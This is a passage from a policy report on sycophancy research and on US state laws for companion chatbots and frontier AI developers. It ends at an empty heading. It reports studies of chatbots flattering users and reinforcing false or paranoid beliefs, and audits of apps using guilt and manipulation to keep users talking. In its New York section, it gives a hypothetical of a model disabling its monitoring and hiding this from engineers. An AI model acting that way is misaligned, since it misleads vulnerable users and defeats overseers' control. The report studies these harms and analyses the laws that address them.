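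The study's best-known figure is that AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The Assembly committee applied this figure to deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour, but according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), it comes from the advice requests and the Reddit posts. For harmful acts, the figure is 47%, which is how often AI endorsed them, not a comparison with humans.

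The 49% also looks like a difference in percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero and no percentage increase on zero gives 51%. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the ordinary advice requests (the human rate of 39% plus 48 points), and the gap is bigger than "49% more often" suggests.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. Those who got the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it.

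The researchers measured these intentions after a single conversation and did not track what people later did. They also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the difference may have arisen because the disapproving chatbot made people more apologetic than usual.

Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 people discuss personal problems every other day for three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or with no AI. On a seven-point scale, satisfaction with real-life social contact averaged 5.51 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group, a small difference. The sycophantic group spent no less time with other people, but its members came to feel almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. When another 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. A company that made its chatbot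 less flattering might therefore lose users to a competitor, which is a good argument for a rule that applies to every company.

### How a chatbot can strengthen a false belief

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how agreement can mislead even a person who reasons perfectly. Such a person weighs each hypothesis h by how well it predicts a new piece of evidence d, following Bayes' rule:

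p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h)

This works as long as the evidence comes from the world, but a sycophantic chatbot produces examples that fit the hypothesis the user has just stated. The user doesn't know this and counts each example as independent support.

Suppose a user is trying to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. She gives a 60% chance to "even numbers rising by two" and a 40% chance to the correct rule, "any even numbers". Suppose also that one in ten sequences of even numbers rises by two. If the chatbot offers 8, 10, 12 because it fits her favourite guess, her confidence in that wrong guess rises from 60% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1), or about 94%. A chatbot that picked even numbers at random would refute the guess nine times out of ten.

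Batista and Griffiths prove that each such user grows surer of her first guess, but that beliefs averaged over many of these users get no closer to the truth. They tested the idea on 557 adults with the same puzzle. Among participants who used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in its default state, 5.9% found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. Among those given random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found it, and average confidence fell by 56.8 points. The puzzle took about five minutes and little depended on the answer, so the result is weak evidence of how strongly the mechanism affects beliefs that people care about.

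Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, apply a similar idea to mental illness. In their account, people who rate answers during a model's training prefer agreement, so the model learns to agree. A user with a paranoid belief gets a fluent, confident reply that supports it. The user restates the belief more strongly, and because each reply depends on the conversation so far, the next one supports it more strongly too. The user may also withdraw from friends and relatives who would have disagreed.

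The evidence for this loop is thin. The researchers ran 300 simulated conversations between two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, one playing the user and the other the chatbot, and found that paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. They had instructed both copies how to behave. Two of the researchers had seen similar patterns among patients in British clinics, but they call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

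### Where the figure of 560,000 people comes from

The Assembly committee also told legislators that roughly 560,000 weekly ChatGPT users may show signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the underlying percentages. Of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week, about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive had recently given the number of weekly users as 800 million, as Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, notes. Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gives the resulting head counts:

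- psychosis or mania: 800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people
- suicidal planning or intent: 800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people

One person can be in both groups, so the two numbers don't add up to a total.

These counts could be just as large if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's mental health. Among 800 million users, many will be psychotic or suicidal for other reasons. To show that the chatbot caused the condition, researchers would need to know how often similar people who don't use it develop the same signs, and whether the signs came before or after heavy use. OpenAI's percentages include neither. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) notes that many people in reported cases of "AI psychosis" already had a mental health condition, though a chatbot may still have made it worse.

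The counts are also uncertain because OpenAI looked for signs in text rather than diagnosing anyone. Suppose that 700 of a million users are in crisis and that the detection software correctly classifies 99% of them and 99% of everyone else. It would flag 693 people who were in crisis and about 9,990 who were not, so only about 6% of the flags would be right. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says its estimates may change materially.

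### Loneliness and dependence over weeks and months

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest randomized trial of loneliness and dependence among these studies. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI asked 981 people, aged 40 on average, to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

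In a month-long trial, people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use. The features they did assign, such as voice and conversation topic, had small effects. People given an engaging voice became less dependent than those who used text, although this advantage faded with heavier use. People assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

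A smaller trial, summarized in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), did have a group without a chatbot. In it, 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming. That counts against the idea that companions are addictive for everyone, but a trial of this size could easily miss a strong effect on a few vulnerable people.

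Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users who had chosen the app themselves, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Users who stayed heavily engaged reported lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with other people in person. Initial engagement did not directly predict later well-being.

This could mean that chatbots crowd out friends, as some fear, or that people lose touch with friends and then turn to a chatbot. The order is unclear because the second survey measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being at the same time. The 63% who did not answer the second survey may also have differed from those who did. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues found no fall in time spent with others, so if chatbots do crowd out friends, it may take longer than three weeks.

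### Reminders, breaks and time limits

New York and California both require operators to tell at least some users that they are talking to a machine. Cheng and colleagues tested a similar disclosure. They showed 801 people the same kinds of written reply to an imagined conflict, telling some that a person wrote it and others that an AI did. People who thought the reply came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower, but sycophantic replies had no measurably weaker effect on their judgment or willingness to apologize.

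That is evidence against relying on disclosure to protect people from flattery, but it doesn't show whether a reminder every three hours would help in a long relationship with a chatbot. Disclosure may still help users who believe a human is writing. The Assembly committee quoted research suggesting that most users know they are talking to a chatbot when they stop to think about it, but respond emotionally anyway.

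The case for break reminders and time limits rests on the link between heavy use and loneliness. SB 1119, a 2026 California bill, proposed default limits for children of one hour per conversation and two hours per day. The trial by Fang and colleagues provides little basis for choosing such limits. Its participants averaged about five minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28, so there is almost no evidence from it about what happens after two or three hours. OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in 2025, but its published results don't separate their effect from that of other changes.

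### Crisis referrals and age checks

OpenAI reported that after it retrained ChatGPT with advice from more than 170 clinicians, experts reviewed 630 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm and found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI also estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in especially hard long conversations. The legislators who wrote AB 1064 thought safeguards tended to fail in conversations of this kind.

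So an operator can improve how its chatbot responds in a crisis, and a law can feasibly require this. However, OpenAI judged the answers by its own standard, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. The figures also cover only the chatbot's replies, not how many people called the crisis line or whether fewer people came to harm. False alarms matter less here than in the user counts, because showing a hotline number to somebody who doesn't need it does little damage. They would matter more if a law required operators to contact parents or the police.

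None of the experiments described here tested age assurance. Character.AI's ban on users under 18, announced after the lawsuits, may eventually let researchers compare teenagers' well-being before and after it. An age check makes a conversation safer only if it triggers some other protection, so its value depends on how well that protection works and how many children get around the check. Most of the research also leaves out minors. Participants averaged 38 years old in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues and 43 in the one by Batista and Griffiths. The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that the full effects on children are unknown.

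### What audits of companion apps found

Rauh and colleagues examined five popular companion apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. One researcher followed a script in each app, from creating an account to cancelling a subscription, and others marked every design feature that worked against the user's interests. All five apps had many features that pushed people to spend money or keep using the app. The team recorded 87 instances in one category, misleading or hidden information. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarizes another audit, which found that five of six major apps used emotional manipulation, such as guilt, when users tried to say goodbye. The manipulation kept people talking significantly longer.

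Rauh and colleagues studied apps from the Irish and British app stores and did not check whether they complied with US state law. Their method would suit such a check well. A tester could write a message about suicide and see whether a referral appears, or keep a conversation going for three hours and see whether the reminder appears.

### Which duties rest on evidence

A duty to limit flattery and manipulation has the best experimental support, but neither New York nor California imposed one in 2025. Researchers have varied how much a chatbot agrees with people and measured the effect on their judgment, and they have found manipulative messages in apps that people use. California removed a rule against manipulative engagement from SB 243, and Newsom vetoed the bill that would have restricted chatbots from putting validation ahead of accuracy.

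A ban on human-like language would probably not address the problem, because sycophantic replies in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were no less persuasive in a cold, machine-like tone. Switching off a chatbot's memory might not solve it either. The chatbots that Ibrahim and colleagues used kept no memory between conversations, and people still felt better understood by them each week. Reducing the flattery itself looks more promising. Stanford reports that Cheng's team has modified models to be less sycophantic, and that even making a reply begin with "wait a minute" makes it more critical.

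Most of the other duties are based on judgment. Requiring crisis referrals is reasonable because they are easy to provide and might save a life, and few researchers would want to run a trial that withheld them from suicidal teenagers. Honesty justifies telling users that a chatbot is not human, whether or not it changes how they feel. The three-hour interval for reminders and the two-hour daily limit are closer to guesses. The rules on sexual content for minors don't depend on trials, since few people would want to wait for one before deciding that a chatbot should not send explicit images to a 13-year-old.

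## Companion-chatbot laws in twelve states by summer 2026

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with companion-chatbot laws by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. In March, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, 53% from Democrats and 46% from Republicans.

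All twelve laws require operators to tell users that a chatbot is not human and to refer suicidal users to help, as the first laws in New York and California did. Most of the new laws, unlike California's SB 243, also restrict what a chatbot may do to keep a minor talking. Rhode Island's law, like New York's, gives operators no extra duties toward minors.

### More frequent reminders

Washington and Oregon enacted their laws in late March 2026, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires operators to tell every user that the chatbot is not human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. For minors the interval is one hour. Connecticut and Georgia also chose one hour for minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* (2026). Connecticut requires the notice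 only if a reasonable user would mistake the chatbot for a human, and it lets operators display a permanent written notice instead.

Oregon kept California's three-hour interval between notices. It also kept the reminder to take a break, which Washington's law lacks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* (2026) suggests that some companies may show hourly notices to everyone rather than vary the interval by age. That would simplify compliance, but there is no more evidence for a one-hour interval than for a three-hour one.

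Washington and Connecticut also require reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, whatever the user's age. An on-screen notice does little good if the chatbot contradicts it when a user asks.

### What happens after the first crisis referral

Washington, unlike California, expressly requires operators to implement their crisis protocol as well as maintain it. The protocol must also cover eating disorders and include reasonable measures against content that encourages self-harm or describes how to do it. Operators must publish the protocol and the number of crisis referrals they made in the previous year.

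Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) adds a second step. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, the chatbot must give contact details and a link for the 988 crisis line. If the operator identifies the user as under 25, the chatbot may offer a youth peer-support line instead. If the user continues to express such thoughts, the chatbot must provide "additional intervention", which the operator must design using clinical best practices and expertise.

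This step matters in long-running cases like Adam Raine's. A chatbot that gave the same hotline number every night would apparently satisfy New York's law, but not Oregon's. Senator Lisa Reynolds, a pediatrician, sponsored the Oregon bill. The head of a crisis-line organization said in Willamette Week's *New Guardrails for AI Companions Could Be Coming to Oregon* (2026) that it tries to turn a crisis into "a moment of intervention, of hope".

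Oregon's act does not define "additional intervention" or specify how far operators should go. An operator might end a role-play, ask whether the user is in immediate danger or offer a conversation with a human counsellor. Operators don't have to notify emergency services or the police. A Virginia bill that failed, SB 796, would have required reasonable efforts to do so in some high-risk situations, and the Future of Privacy Forum reports that it raised serious concerns about privacy and users' safety.

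Connecticut, Colorado and Georgia also require a further response to users who remain in crisis. In Connecticut, the chatbot must refer these users to mental health services in a way consistent with clinical best practices. This duty is more definite than Oregon's, but it may require little more than another referral.

### Limits on techniques that prolong use

If a Washington operator knows that a user is a minor, or directs its chatbot to minors, it must take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause the chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship. The law lists eight:

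- prompting the user to return for emotional support or company;
- praising the user excessively to build attachment or prolong use;
- imitating a romantic partner;
- feigning distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave, cut down or delete the account;
- promoting isolation from family and friends, or complete reliance on the chatbot for emotional support;
- encouraging the user to keep things from parents or other trusted adults;
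- discouraging breaks or suggesting frequent returns;
- presenting gifts or purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going.

Several of these correspond to features that Megan Garcia blamed for her son's death, and the item on leaving addresses the guilt-inducing goodbyes that an audit found in companion apps. Washington also requires reasonable measures against "suggestive dialogue" with minors, which would cover the sexualized written conversations that California's rule on explicit images seems to miss.

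Oregon's list is shorter. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from giving minors rewards or affirmations meant to maximize their time on it, making them feel guilty for leaving, or misrepresenting its identity, abilities or training data. They must also prevent statements that would lead a reasonable person to believe the chatbot is human, "including" statements that simulate emotional dependence or romantic interest.

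Operators could argue that only deceptive messages count, because the wording could mean that. Under that reading, the act would not restrict a chatbot from writing to a 14-year-old, "I'm only a program, but I can't cope without you," since the message simulates dependence but would not make anyone think a human wrote it. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the act as restricting simulated dependence in itself, which is probably what the legislature intended.

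### The ban that Connecticut did not pass

Some accounts of Connecticut's SB 5 describe a much stricter law. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026), the bill prohibited offering companion chatbots to minors if it was reasonably foreseeable that they were capable of any of eight kinds of harmful conduct. The firm thought this rule might effectively ban chatbots for minors. The rule was close to California's AB 1064, which Newsom had vetoed. Tobey and colleagues repeated the description in September.

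The signed act, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), contains no such ban. The stricter wording seems to come from the bill before the state Senate amended it in April. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026) could prolong the confusion, because its heading still describes a ban based on what a companion is capable of, while the text below sets out the amended rule.

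Under that rule, an operator that knows or has reason to believe that a user is a minor may provide a companion only if it has taken measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent certain conduct. This includes encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, discouraging the minor from seeking professional help, and engaging in romantic or sexual interactions. It also includes Washington's eight techniques, worded slightly differently. The operator must also offer minors and their parents tools to manage screen time and account settings.

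A court would therefore compare an operator's safeguards with those of other companies, rather than ask what its chatbot could foreseeably do. This requirement could become stricter as the industry improves. But the act does not name a standard or a body to write one, so if most companies' safeguards were poor, an operator with equally poor ones could claim to comply.

The final list also lacks an item, described by DLA Piper, that would have barred chatbots from putting validation of a minor's beliefs above accuracy or safety. The law firm had warned that this item might provoke First Amendment challenges and claims of political bias. Of all the items, it came closest to addressing the harm measured in the sycophancy experiments. Washington and Connecticut restrict excessive praise, but a chatbot can tell a teenager that she was right to cut off a friend without praising her.

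### Frontier developers' employees in the same act

SB 5 also protects frontier developers' employees who are responsible for assessing or managing catastrophic risk and related incidents, as California's SB 53 does. Since October 2026, a frontier developer may not have a policy or contract that allows retaliation against these employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel.

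Connecticut copied the thresholds of the frontier laws but few of their duties. Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) notes that developers do not have to adopt safety plans, and the Future of Privacy Forum adds that they do not have to publish transparency reports or report critical safety incidents to the state. The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, or 0.0002% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop the violation, which would probably worry a developer more than the fine.

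The act covers both subjects because it is a collection of small bills. A broader AI bill had failed in 2025 after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto. In 2026, Senator James Maroney combined the work of several committees in a single amendment that replaced the whole text of SB 5, according to PPC Land's *Connecticut's AI bill targets companion bots, hiring tools and frontier models* (2026). The Senate passed it 32 to 4. The final act has 39 sections, including some on hiring software, social media and layoffs.

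Connecticut's act gives frontier AI and companion chatbots separate definitions, duties and penalties, unlike the joint bills in Utah, Tennessee, Nebraska and Illinois. As a result, its new whistleblower rules do little to protect an engineer who discovers that a companion chatbot is encouraging a child to self-harm, because harm to one child is not a catastrophic risk. She would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected illegal conduct. Connecticut passed its act in the same spring that the four joint bills failed, partly because the act required much less of frontier developers.

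### Which chatbots and which users

Washington's and Connecticut's definitions, like California's, depend on whether a chatbot can sustain a relationship over several interactions. Oregon uses New York's narrower three-part test of memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue.

The laws in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover chatbots whether or not they form a relationship with the user. According to Tobey and colleagues, these laws apply to chatbots that simulate human conversation and interaction, which describes nearly every chatbot. Tobey and colleagues also include Connecticut in this group, but the signed act is narrower. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) summarizes the state's final definition as a system open to the general public that "primarily" simulates human conversation and interaction.

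Because the definition is so broad, the exemptions largely determine which products the law covers. The April text of the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026) had eleven exemptions, including one for theme-park characters that talk only about the park. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026) proposed a twelfth, for features inside other software that are not meant to provide companionship. Hawaii's law, by contrast, has no exemptions for business chatbots or other narrow uses.

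States also differ on when an operator must treat a user as a minor. In California, the operator must have actual knowledge that the user is a minor. Oregon and Connecticut also cover operators that have "reason to believe" this, which may oblige a company to act on clues in a conversation. Colorado requires operators to estimate users' ages by commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods. Georgia has a similar duty, but only where it is proportionate to the risk that a user could reach features that may generate sexually explicit content. Georgia, Idaho and Nebraska also require tools for parents.

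The table compares California's first law with four of the new ones. The entries for Colorado's notice interval and enforcement come from the April text, which the Senate later amended.

| | Chatbots covered | When a user counts as a minor | Notices to minors | Design limits for minors | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Operator knows | Every 3 hours, with a break reminder | None on prolonging use | Injured users |
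| Washington | Can sustain a relationship | Operator knows, or directs the chatbot to minors | At the start, then hourly | Eight manipulative techniques | Attorney general and users |
| Oregon | Simulates a relationship in three listed ways | Operator knows or has reason to believe | Every 3 hours, with a break reminder | Rewards, guilt on leaving, simulated dependence | Injured users |
| Connecticut | Can sustain a relationship | Operator knows or has reason to believe | Hourly or permanent, if the chatbot could pass for human | Similar eight techniques, plus other listed harms | Attorney general |
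| Colorado | Primarily simulates conversation | Operator knows; must estimate age | Permanent, or at the start and every 3 hours | Rewards, simulated dependence | Attorney general |

### Who can sue

Oregon lets anyone injured by a violation sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Washington treats a violation as an unfair or deceptive practice under its Consumer Protection Act, which also allows private suits. But *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) points out that Washington's new law sets no fixed sum, so users there have less incentive to sue than users in Oregon or California.

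Elsewhere, attorneys general do most of the enforcing. In March, Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, listed the attorney general as the only enforcer in the bills that became law in Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Iowa, although legislators could still have changed this before final passage. (Arizona's HB 2311 had passed one chamber by then too, but Arizona is not among the twelve states with laws.)

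An attorney general can act before anyone is hurt, and the penalties can be large. Under Colorado's April text, each unlawful reply was a separate violation with a $5,000 penalty, so 30 manipulative messages to one teenager could have cost the operator $150,000. That money would have gone to the state rather than to the teenager's family.

### One teenager in four states

Suppose that in January 2027 a 15-year-old starts using a companion app without giving her age. The app remembers earlier chats and asks unprompted how she is feeling, and the company advertises it to adults. One evening she talks to it for three and a half hours and mentions her ninth-grade biology test. When she says goodnight, the chatbot replies that it will be lonely without her.

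**California.** Under SB 243, the operator has no special duties toward her unless it knows she is a minor, and her remark about ninth grade may not be enough. If the operator knew, it would have to remind her to take a break after three hours, but the law has no rule against the goodbye message.

In Washington, like an adult, she gets two notices that the chatbot is not human, one at the start and one after three hours. Under the rules for minors, she would get four, and the operator would have to take reasonable measures against messages like the one she received at bedtime. Those rules apply only if the operator knows her age or the app is "directed to minors", a phrase the law does not define. The advertising supports the company's case that the app is not directed to minors, but the cast of characters from teenage television shows might weaken it.

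**Connecticut.** The mention of ninth grade probably gives the operator reason to believe she is under 18. To keep providing the companion, the operator must have the tools for parents and industry-standard safeguards against manipulative goodbyes. It would be in a stronger position if she had entered a false birth date that made her 21, because the act protects operators that had reason to believe a user was an adult from liability under the list of prohibited conduct. The act has no rule for cases where the evidence of age conflicts.

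**Colorado** requires the operator to estimate the user's age rather than wait for her to reveal it. If the estimate shows that she is a minor, the operator must use technically feasible measures to prevent statements that simulate emotional dependence, which probably include the goodbye message. However, the official summary applies these duties when an operator "knows" that a user is a minor. If the software put the chance that she was under 18 at 60%, the operator might say that it had made its estimate and still did not know.

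Colorado's law therefore gives her the best chance of having her age checked, while Connecticut's requires the company to act on what she has already revealed. However, age estimation may involve collecting more information about everybody, including adults, and a duty to notice clues gives companies a reason to analyse private conversations more closely.

### Are general assistants exempt?

Industry groups argue that companies cannot tell which products these laws cover. CCIA (2026) warned that the definition in an earlier version of Connecticut's bill could include customer service chatbots, productivity tools and wellness apps. CCIA expected companies facing unclear rules and large penalties to limit features or restrict access. Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) made a similar complaint about Washington's definitions and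 requirements.

Washington's and Connecticut's laws probably cover the best-known assistants, such as ChatGPT, for the same reasons as California's, because their definitions and their exemptions for business and productivity chatbots are similar. Connecticut also exempts narrow, task-specific tools, but a general assistant doesn't fit that exemption.

OpenAI would have a harder case in Oregon, where the exemption covers only products that operate "solely" for productivity or education, which ChatGPT does not. The company could still argue, as it could in New York, that ChatGPT does not meet the law's definition. In Colorado, it could argue that ChatGPT primarily answers questions and does tasks, and that conversation is only the means of doing so.

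The objection is strongest for products in between, such as a mathematics tutoring chatbot that remembers a pupil and asks about her weekend. Washington exempts educational tools used in schools only if they support specific curriculum goals and "do not provide open-ended conversational companionship". A little friendliness might keep the pupil working, but too much could bring the tutor under the law. The company could avoid the problem by limiting the tutor to mathematics, although some pupils might then stop using it.

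Some of the duties are vague as well. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that Washington's law does not define "excessive praise" or "trusted adult", and that the rule against withholding information from parents could be hard to apply amid family conflict or abuse. That last problem is reduced because the rule covers only techniques that start or prolong an emotional relationship with the chatbot. Advising an abused child to call a hotline before confronting a parent, for example, should not violate it.

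Colorado may settle some questions about its law by regulation. Its attorney general released proposed rules on 11 August 2026, and Tobey and colleagues think the rules may shape enforcement. Washington's law gives no agency the power to define "directed to minors", according to Gluck, so operators there may have to wait for a court to define the term.

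## Frontier laws in New York and Illinois, 2026

New York and Illinois adopted frontier laws in 2026 that follow California's SB 53 closely, often word for word. New York did so after dropping most of a stricter bill. Illinois started with the California text and added the yearly independent audit that SB 1047 and the first draft of RAISE had included.

### How California's text replaced New York's

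Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature would rewrite it. In her approval memo, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), she objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Her objection had some basis, because the bill prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm but did not specify how much risk was unreasonable. The rewrite solved this problem by dropping the prohibition.

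Hochul's opening offer was a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Talks seemed to have reached a stalemate before legislative leaders won a handful of changes. The amendment enacting the deal reached the legislature on 6 January 2026 and passed its second chamber on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original act was due to take effect 90 days after Hochul signed it in December, so its ban on releasing dangerous models seems to have been in force for about a week in March before the amendment repealed it.

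In the amended text from the New York State Senate, the definitions of catastrophic risk and frontier model come from SB 53. So do the ten topics of the safety plan, the transparency reports, the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use and the ban on false statements. Besides the release ban, the sponsors lost several provisions:

- The maximum penalties fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.
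- Developers no longer have to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.
- State officials lost the right to see a safety plan with almost nothing blacked out.
- Smaller models that a developer makes by distillation (training on a larger model's output) no longer count unless they pass 10^26 operations themselves. The June bill covered them once their computing cost passed $5 million.

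The measure of a company's size also changed from spending on computing power to revenue. Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* pointed out that this would leave out companies that had built powerful models but were not yet earning much.

Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) also lists an annual audit and whistleblower protection among the provisions that the amendment removed. But the bill that Hochul signed contained neither, because both had been dropped before the Senate voted in June 2025.

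### Faster reports of the same few events

New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. According to Berman and Oberfield, strong efforts to extend this to as many as 15 days, as in California, failed. The time runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has enough facts to reasonably believe so. Suppose engineers find evidence on a Monday morning that a model has disabled its monitoring and hidden this from them. If the event qualifies, the developer must report it to New York by Thursday morning, but might have until the Tuesday two weeks later to report it to California.

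The list of reportable events shrank, however. The June bill covered the theft of model weights, a model acting on its own without a user's request, the critical failure of safety controls, and unauthorized use. Such an event was reportable if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The amended act uses California's list, under which a developer usually doesn't have to report stolen weights unless someone dies or is injured. New York will probably lose more information from the shorter list than it gains from the shorter deadline.

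### A regulator that can make rules

New York's most distinctive addition is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. The department has led on cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The office can adopt rules to implement the act "as needed" and may consider further reporting and publication requirements, such as follow-up information after an incident. California's Office of Emergency Services has no such general rulemaking power.

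This power could matter because the act itself is so similar to SB 53. The office might be able to require reports of stolen weights, for example, since that would be a reporting requirement. The power probably doesn't extend to banning a release or ordering an audit.

The sponsors also won two small changes to the wording of the safety plan requirement. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A court might find little difference, but the new office could specify by rule how much detail a plan needs.

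A large developer must file a statement with the office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement names the company's contact people and owners, and the company must renew it every two years. A private company lists everyone who owns 5% or more, including former owners from the past five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more, and many such companies have none. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. This is a registration system rather than a licensing system, since the act gives the office no express power to reject a company because its models are unsafe.

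Large developers also each pay a pro rata share of the office's costs. If the office cost $4 million a year and eight companies had equal shares, each would pay $500,000.

New York's amended act has no whistleblower protection. Any member of the public can report an incident, including a company's employees, but an employee fired for doing so would have to rely on general employment law. New York also requires no audit, so the new office will depend heavily on what the companies report about themselves.

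### Illinois starts from the California text

Senator Mary Edly-Allen announced SB 315 on 13 May 2026, after her joint bill SB 3261 had stalled. SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to MeriTalk, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and its ten topics for the safety plan. It resembles New York's law in its 72-hour deadline, ownership statement (yearly in Illinois), fee, and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is about 0.6% of annual revenue. Developers must report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties.

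The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its safety plan and audit requirements begin a year later. California already requires large developers to have a plan, so the delay matters mainly for the audit.

### What the audit tests

Each year, a large developer must hire an outside auditor to check whether it complies with Section 10 of the act. That section requires the company to publish a safety plan and follow it, publish transparency reports, send the state its summaries of risk from internal use, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk or its own compliance. The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviation and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has given senior staff the power to carry out the rules.

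The auditor has to check only whether a company followed its own plan, not whether the plan is adequate. Suppose a company promises in its plan to add extra safeguards if a model raises novices' success at a simulated bioweapon task by 20% or more. If testers measure 18%, the company can release the model without the safeguards and still follow its plan, even if most biologists would have set the limit at 5%. If testers measure 22%, the same release would be a material deviation. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) gives the same interpretation of the requirement.

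The ban on false statements could lead the auditor to examine a model's dangers more directly. If a company announced that a model could not help anyone make a weapon, an auditor who saw test results suggesting otherwise would have to ask whether the announcement was true.

The rules on incident reports and whistleblowers are outside Section 10, so the auditor need not check whether the company told the state about every incident, unless the company promised to do so in its safety plan. Some summaries suggest a broader audit. For example, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an audit of compliance with the act's obligations.

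An audit of this kind is more useful when the company's plan is specific. The NYU center quotes one company's statement that "we may also solicit external expert input". This wording commits the company to nothing, so an auditor could not find a violation. New York's requirement that plans be detailed may help, because a company that publishes one plan for all three states will have to meet the strictest state's standard.

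### Who sees the audit report

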